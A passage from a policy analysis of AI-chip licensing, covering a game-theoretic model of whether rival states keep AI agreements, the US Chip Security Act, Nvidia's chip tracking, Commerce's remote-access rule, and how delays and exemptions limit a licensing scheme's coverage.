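Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for U. If states valued resources in proportion to their amount, winning might be worth 2 to 10 times as much as the agreement. If they mainly wanted to keep what they had, winning would be worth only slightly more than the agreement. Aarne and Petrie set P at 10%, based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They use a higher figure because the survey estimates allowed for possible cooperation between states, and because a race could also lead to a major war.

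With these values, q must stay below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. To find the risk of catastrophe that would deter a state however sure it was of winning, set q to 1. The condition becomes U × (1 − P) < 1, which means

P > 1 − 1 ÷ U.

(Copies of the paper may print this threshold as 1 ÷ U, which is correct only when U is 2.)

| Value of winning (U) | Highest q if P is 10% | Highest q if P is one third | P needed for stability at every q |
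|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 50% | 67% |

Moving first should normally give a state at least an even chance of beating an equal rival. At a 10% risk, an agreement would therefore fail from the start if the states valued winning at 3. If they valued it at 2, the agreement would survive only if moving first gave very little advantage. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements could be stable, but they acknowledge that this depends heavily on the modest value they give U.

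Their last threshold also makes high-risk agreements look safer than they are, because the model treats P as fixed. A state certain to win could spend some of its lead on making its AI safer, which would lower P and make defection attractive again.

A leader also has to want to join. Suppose it would win the race 80% of the time, with U at 1.5 and P at 10%. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, so it would refuse an equal agreement worth 1. But racing is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the laggard, which could offer the leader a larger share of computing or more votes and still do far better than by racing. In this example, supplier states would be right to reject equal shares, but that wouldn't justify rejecting all sharing.

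Shared licences could raise or lower q. If the other members can refuse to license a defector's chips, the defector loses computing power and q falls. But if the defector has secretly found a way around the licence check, its rivals may still be restricted when it starts racing, and q rises. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based only on verification could be more stable if members detect cheating quickly, because the other side could then respond at once with its own unrestricted chips.

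### Where the model is weakest

Losing a race to another country would be bad for most governments, but probably not as bad as extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede this, and the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose losing is worth 0.5 instead of nothing, with U still 1.5 and P still 10%. The condition becomes

0.9 × (1.5q + 0.5 × (1 − q)) < 1,

so q must stay below 61% instead of 74%. A state that has less to fear from losing has more reason to gamble.

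A sovereignty guarantee that would survive a race would make losing less terrible, which by itself would make racing more tempting. But it might also reduce the value of winning, since the winner would have promised not to dominate the loser. If U fell from 1.5 to 1.3, the limit on q would rise again to 76%. In this model, a guarantee helps to keep the peace only if it restrains the winner enough to offset the added temptation to race.

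The model also gives both states the same values. In practice, one might value winning at 1.2 and the other at 3. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the first would keep the agreement unless its chance of winning exceeded 93%, but the second would break it at anything above 37%. The agreement's stability therefore depends on the state that is more tempted to break it. Each government also acts on its own estimates. Both could think they had an 80% chance of winning by moving first, and one might not believe in the danger of catastrophe at all.

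Having more than two states changes the result less than one might expect. Suppose five equal states share the world's resources and each values winning everything at 5. With a 10% risk, each keeps the agreement only while its chance of winning is below 1 ÷ (5 × 0.9), or about 22%, compared with 20% if moving first gave no advantage. For two equal states that each value winning at 2, the limit is 56% and the chance without a first-move advantage is 50%. In both cases, the agreement fails if moving first improves a state's chance of winning by more than about a ninth.

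But the five supplier states have different stakes in the AI race. The Netherlands is not trying to dominate the world through AI, and it would lose much less from an American victory than China would. It is more likely to break an agreement by letting ASML sell machines that the other members wanted to withhold. The model omits this kind of defection, even though the Match Act is meant to prevent it.

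The model also leaves out the suppliers' power to punish a defector. A state that broke an agreement and then lost access to Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines or Korean memory could not easily expand its computing power, which would lower its chance of winning, so the divided supply chain could make an agreement more stable. But it would restrain China much more than the United States, because the other suppliers are American partners and their toolmakers need American parts. China would have reason to question whether those governments would cut off the United States if it defected first.

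## How the dispute over authority limits deployment

No AI chip on sale in December 2026 needs a chip licence to run, and no American law requires one. The United States has gone further than the other supplier states in following chips after delivery. It now regulates where some exported chips may be located and who may rent them, but it cannot stop a chip remotely.

### From blocked chips to reported locations

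An early American plan would have come much closer to offline licensing. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters that he was preparing a bill that would make regulators require location tracking for exported chips. It would also have stopped a chip from starting up unless it was properly licensed under export controls. This would have tied the chip's operation to its export licence, in effect making the Commerce Department the issuer of licences to operate chips.

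The bill Foster later sponsored called for location tracking but dropped the second part. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster, Bill Huizenga and others introduced a House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) also states that if the new mechanisms help to detect smuggling, the United States could relax its export controls and send partner countries larger shipments with less delay.

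Later versions required less of the chip itself. In August 2025 a text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) still required every exported chip to have a mechanism that permits location verification. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), written in June 2026 for the annual defence bill, accepts anything that reliably shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Timed messages to a trusted server would qualify, but so would regular audits at the buyer's site, which require nothing new inside the chip. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad could instead attest at intervals that it still has them all.

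Under the June text, Commerce would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to require and a year to issue the final rule. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies and could record each exported chip's location and current user. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States or to factories that only make chips to other companies' designs.

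The Chip Security Act has met little open opposition in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. The defence bill now expected to include it is more contentious. WKNO's *House passes Pentagon funding and limits on stock trades* (2026) reports that the House passed its version in July by only 216 to 212, after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the final package, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Eastland reports that the three bills had changed little, and that the Chip Security Act would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism".

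Two days later, Congress had still not held a final vote and senators were disputing other parts of the package, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, the head of an AI safety advocacy group said there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. That estimate may be too low, because he gave it before news of the chairman's approval and because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

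### What the June text leaves open

The June text neither requires nor forbids an off-switch. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms, such as kill switches or geofencing (limiting a chip to a set area), that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality". It also leaves Commerce's other export powers intact. Unlike the 2025 bill that CSIS described, the June text does not prohibit features that disable a chip without due process.

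The bill could still lead to chip licences at a later stage. Within two years of enactment, then annually for three years, Commerce would have to assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed. The assessment would have to cover methods of preventing unauthorised use, a description that fits chip licences. Commerce could then require the stronger mechanisms within two years of finishing the assessment. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the first assessment would be due by December 2028, and a requirement based on it could come as late as December 2030.

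The United States would decide on any such requirement, and the text gives foreign governments no vote. Commerce must consult other American departments, industry and the public, and work out how its rules can apply in countries with their own data laws.

### Tracking without an off-switch

Nvidia has started to require tracking of some customers before any law requires it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some foreign AI cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a data centre has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software, introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Scher and Thiergart estimated that millions of AI-relevant chips already existed in 2024. If there were only two million, Fleet Intelligence would cover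 about 5% of them, and its share of today's larger stock must be smaller.

Fleet Intelligence lets Commerce audit the chips, and Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery. If an audit finds chips missing, Commerce and Nvidia can refuse future sales or begin an investigation, but the missing chips will keep working. The chip maker and the exporting state share the work of tracking, and the host state has no formal role.

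Commerce's rule of November 2026 regulates how chips are used after delivery, as well as where they are. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* makes the rule look broader than it is. It lists the five countries that now need export licences, but omits the exemption for American companies there and the computing threshold for remote access. Both matter to data centre operators deciding whether they need permission. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

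A chip licence measured in clock cycles could not enforce that last exemption alone, so the issuer would have to rely on what the data centre reported about its customers. The rule begins to collect such information. According to The National Law Review, exporters that use the exemption for American companies must file monthly reports naming the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type and number of chips. An issuer would want a similar register for every chip it licensed.

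The rule also gives buyers a new reason to worry about depending on Commerce. In the preamble, BIS asserts that an older control already applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that violated that control to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's assertions about past deployments "contestable". If Commerce had been issuing chip licences, a data centre operator could have lost the use of its chips over conduct it believed was legal.

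Commerce's authority to regulate remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS earlier pressed Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Nvidia says it supports a law that would grant those powers. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and data centres that were already serving the restricted companies have until 17 February to obtain a licence.

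### The reasons given for stopping at location

The companies' stated objections concern cost, feasibility and customers' trust. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee against "burdensome" tracking requirements. They asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. Nvidia feared that foreign customers would lose trust in its chips and buy elsewhere. These objections were to location checks alone, and a mechanism that could stop the chips would have drawn stronger ones.

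Supporters of the Chip Security Act had a narrower aim from the start: catching smugglers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee says the bill carries out that plan and drew on technical help from the administration and feedback from industry. The June text calls for techniques that are already feasible when the law takes effect, a condition that location checks meet but off-switches built into the hardware do not.

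None of these documents gives the lack of an agreed issuer as a reason for leaving out licences. They were probably written on the assumption that the United States would be in charge. The dispute over authority seems to have influenced the bill indirectly, through Nvidia's worry about foreign customers. Those customers would have less reason to distrust a mechanism if their own governments helped control it.

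### Engineering, cost and authority

In January 2024 CNAS estimated that the necessary engineering would take 18 months to four years, so work started then would finish between July 2025 and January 2028. Ansari found in April 2026 that hardware off-switches still had no working prototype, which makes the early date look far too optimistic, but the later one hasn't yet passed. CNAS's estimate also assumed that somebody was paying for the work, so the missing prototype may reflect a lack of demand as much as technical difficulty.

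Location checks need much less engineering because existing Nvidia chips can prove their identity. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that chipmakers could introduce the checks in as little as six months. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years.

The direct cost of location checks is also small. The institute's researchers suggested that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the checks would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the government would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That estimate excludes what exporters would spend to meet new licence conditions, because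 nobody is entitled to an export licence.

Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. The highest estimate of the cost of location checks for a year of servers is about half a per cent of that. Lost sales are therefore a more plausible motive for the industry's resistance than the cost of the checks. Chip licences would cost more than location checks, since somebody would have to design the hardware, sign the renewals and compensate owners for mistaken shutdowns, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for them.

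Industry resistance has also been easier to overcome than the dispute over authority. An industry group that included Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Nvidia then made tracking compulsory for some customers within weeks of a scandal linking its chief executive to a company under investigation for export violations.

The dispute over authority delays deployment because engineers can't finish a licensing circuit until they know whose public keys it should accept, how many signatures it should require and what the chip should do when a licence expires. A firmware design could leave these settings open until after the sale, but the chip maker would then control them. If the keys are fixed in the circuit, governments must choose who issues licences before production.

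Designing a chip takes two to three years, so for a chip reaching buyers in January 2028, governments would have had to choose the license issuers between January 2025 and January 2026. A scheme that begins in 2028 will therefore probably have to rely on firmware, whose signing key the chip maker holds. For a chip sold from January 2030, governments would need to choose the issuers by January 2028 at the latest.

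Engineering and political will are the main obstacles to a purely American licensing scheme, while a shared scheme also depends on settling who has authority. Even if every government accepted Commerce as the sole issuer of licenses, chip makers would still have to build and test a secure mechanism, which might take years. Once a secure chip was ready, Commerce could try to require it for exports without foreign consent, though buyers might turn to other suppliers. Rival states, however, could not adopt shared licensing until they had agreed on the members, the voting rule and control of the firmware.

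### How delay adds to the unlicensed stock

Every year without licensing, more chips are sold that can run without a license. Based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long older chips last, chips sold in December 2027 could still be useful for frontier AI until at least autumn 2030, and perhaps until late 2031.

Suppose that licensing begins on 1 January 2028 and that every chip sold from then on needs a licence. Call the computing power of all AI chips sold in 2026 one unit, and assume that each year's sales provide 2.5 times as much as the year before. If nobody retires old chips, the unlicensed stock at the end of 2027 is

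2.5 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 2.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 4.17 units.

Sales in 2028 add 6.25 units, all of them licensed, so at the end of that year the scheme covers

6.25 ÷ (4.17 + 6.25) ≈ 60%

of the world's AI computing power. The table compares this with two less favourable cases. In one, sales stop growing after 2027. In the other, they keep growing, but half of all new computing power goes to exempt data centres in the United States and another tenth comes from unlicensed Chinese chips. These proportions are illustrative.

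| End of year | All new chips licensed, sales growing | All new chips licensed, sales flat | 40% of new computing power licensed, sales growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60% | 38% | 24% |
| 2029 | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| 2030 | 94% | 64% | 37% |

While chip sales grow this fast, exemptions reduce a licensing scheme's coverage more than a late start does. If a scheme covers every new chip, the chips it covers soon outnumber those sold before it began. But a scheme that exempts American data centres and misses Chinese chips can never cover more than 40% of the total.

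Even 94% coverage would leave 4.17 units outside the scheme, more than four times the computing power of all the chips sold in 2026. This gap would matter under the treaty draft discussed earlier, because even 16 H100 chips could eventually reach the draft's limit for a training run. It might not matter to a government that wants to slow a rival's largest laboratories, which need the newest chips in large numbers.

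If the scheme began in 2030 instead of 2028, it would still cover 60% of computing power after one year, but the unlicensed stock would be about 26 units, more than six times as large as with a 2028 start. Buyers who expected licensing could also stock up, as Chinese factories did with foreign chipmaking tools. If they moved a fifth of their 2028 purchases to 2027, coverage at the end of 2028 would fall from 60% to 48%.

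Petrie's firmware update could in principle bring older chips into the scheme, but owners who are hiding chips would be the least likely to install it, even if refusing barred them from future purchases.

### Buyers who turn to other chips

Chip licences could also lead some buyers to choose chips that don't need them. A growing supply of unlicensed chips would make American chipmakers and officials more reluctant to introduce licensing, since they would expect the chipmakers to lose more sales.

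The June text of the Chip Security Act anticipates this problem. It orders Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are, and to waive the requirements if it chooses, provided it finds that they

- place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- are inconsistent with national security;
- cannot be rescued by other export controls, because enough foreign chips outside the requirements are available.

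Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and supporting figures. A successful foreign chip industry could therefore end even location checks.

For now, the supply of substitutes is limited. In 2025 Transformer judged Huawei and other Chinese competitors to be far behind American companies in quality and scale, though China reportedly aimed to triple its AI chip production in 2026. China's largest contract chipmakers still have less than a tenth of the world market, and most of any extra output would probably go first to Chinese buyers because they are short of advanced chips.

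Nvidia is already losing those buyers to export controls and China's own import restrictions. It has stopped selling its H200 to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Licensing can therefore hardly drive these buyers away, and it might win some of them back if Washington came to accept a licensed chip as safe to sell and Beijing allowed companies to buy it.

The greater risk is in countries that can still choose, such as Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. A government there might accept a slower Chinese chip for its hospitals and ministries to avoid a foreign off-switch, while its companies kept buying American chips for training. Designing its own chip would be harder. Under the November rule, factories that use American technology need an American licence to ship certain advanced chips for designers that the United States has not approved or authorised.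 Holland & Knight note that designers from many countries, including Israel, cannot get authorised status under the rule and so have to seek approval. The rule makes it harder to build substitutes outside China, but it gives those countries another reason to want independence from American decisions.

### Licences for high-risk destinations

Governments could begin licensing before they agree on a worldwide scheme. The easiest start under American law would be to require chip licences only for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. Commerce already requires export licences for these shipments, and the June text would let it vary its security requirements by region. The United States would issue the chip licences, so nobody would have to negotiate a voting rule.

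Smugglers would respond by buying where licences were not required. If chips for Malaysia needed renewals but identical chips for Canada did not, a shell company could order in Canada and ship the chips to China from there. Commerce could close this route by requiring licences everywhere and varying their length, with one week for a risky buyer and one year for a trusted one. A chip smuggled out of Canada would then stop working within a year. But Canadian hospitals and companies would also depend on American renewals, which they would not under the original plan.

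This start would also confirm the buyers' complaint about unequal treatment. If, like the November rule, it exempted American companies, a Malaysian data centre could lose its chips while an American competitor nearby faced no such risk. A Malaysian firm might reasonably pay more for unlicensed chips, or rent from the American competitor instead of buying its own.

### Licences among allies

A few allies could also license some of their own chips jointly. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Britain each held a key, and 10,000 research chips spread across the five countries needed signatures from any three. Without putting hospitals or banks at risk, the allies could find out how often renewals arrive late, how owners recover from a lost key and whether small members make their own decisions.

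The trial would do little about smuggling or secret training at first, because these governments have less reason to fear one another's data centres. It would be useful because it would produce a tested standard that other countries could examine. For that, the United States would have to put some of its own chips under the shared rule. The June text wouldn't require this, since it doesn't apply to chips in the United States, but American laboratories could volunteer.

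A standard that allies designed for themselves might be hard to open to others. If China asked to join later, the five founders would have to add its key and perhaps raise the number of signatures required. China would also ask who had written the firmware and inspected the factories. A trial in which Nvidia kept the firmware key would have given the allies practice in voting, but it would not have helped them answer that question. The founders could prepare for new members by letting outside observers inspect the hardware from the start.

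### Hardware shipped with licensing switched off

Makers could also build the licensing circuits into every new chip but leave them inactive until governments reached an agreement. This would be the most direct way to deal with the growing stock of unlicensed chips. In the example with growing sales, if all chips sold in 2028 and 2029 had inactive circuits and governments agreed to switch them on in January 2030, about 84% of the world's AI computing power could come under licences at once. Without the circuits, licensing would begin with no chips covered and an unlicensed stock of 26 units.

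Leaving the licensing circuits inactive would postpone the choice of voting rule, but not the question of who may switch them on. If the maker could do so with a firmware update, a foreign buyer would in effect own a chip with a hidden American off-switch, which is close to what China accused Nvidia of selling. Nvidia would also find it harder to keep saying that its chips contain no kill switches. If activation needed the owner's consent, an owner planning a secret training run would refuse, though honest owners might agree.

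A more acceptable rule might require two signatures to activate the licensing circuits, one from the exporting state and one from the state that first imported the chip. The circuits would contain both public keys from the start. The United States would gain no power over chips in a country that refused to sign, but if that country later joined an agreement, its existing chips could come under licences without being replaced.

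The makers would have to know the importing country's key before they built chips for that country, or load the key securely before delivery. A smuggled chip would still carry the key of the country that first imported it. That country and the United States could sign an order to activate licensing on the chip, but the order would work only if the new owner installed it, and an owner in China would have good reason not to. Inactive circuits would help to prepare for an agreement between governments, but would do little against smugglers in the meantime. Buyers would pay for the extra hardware even if their governments never agreed to use it.
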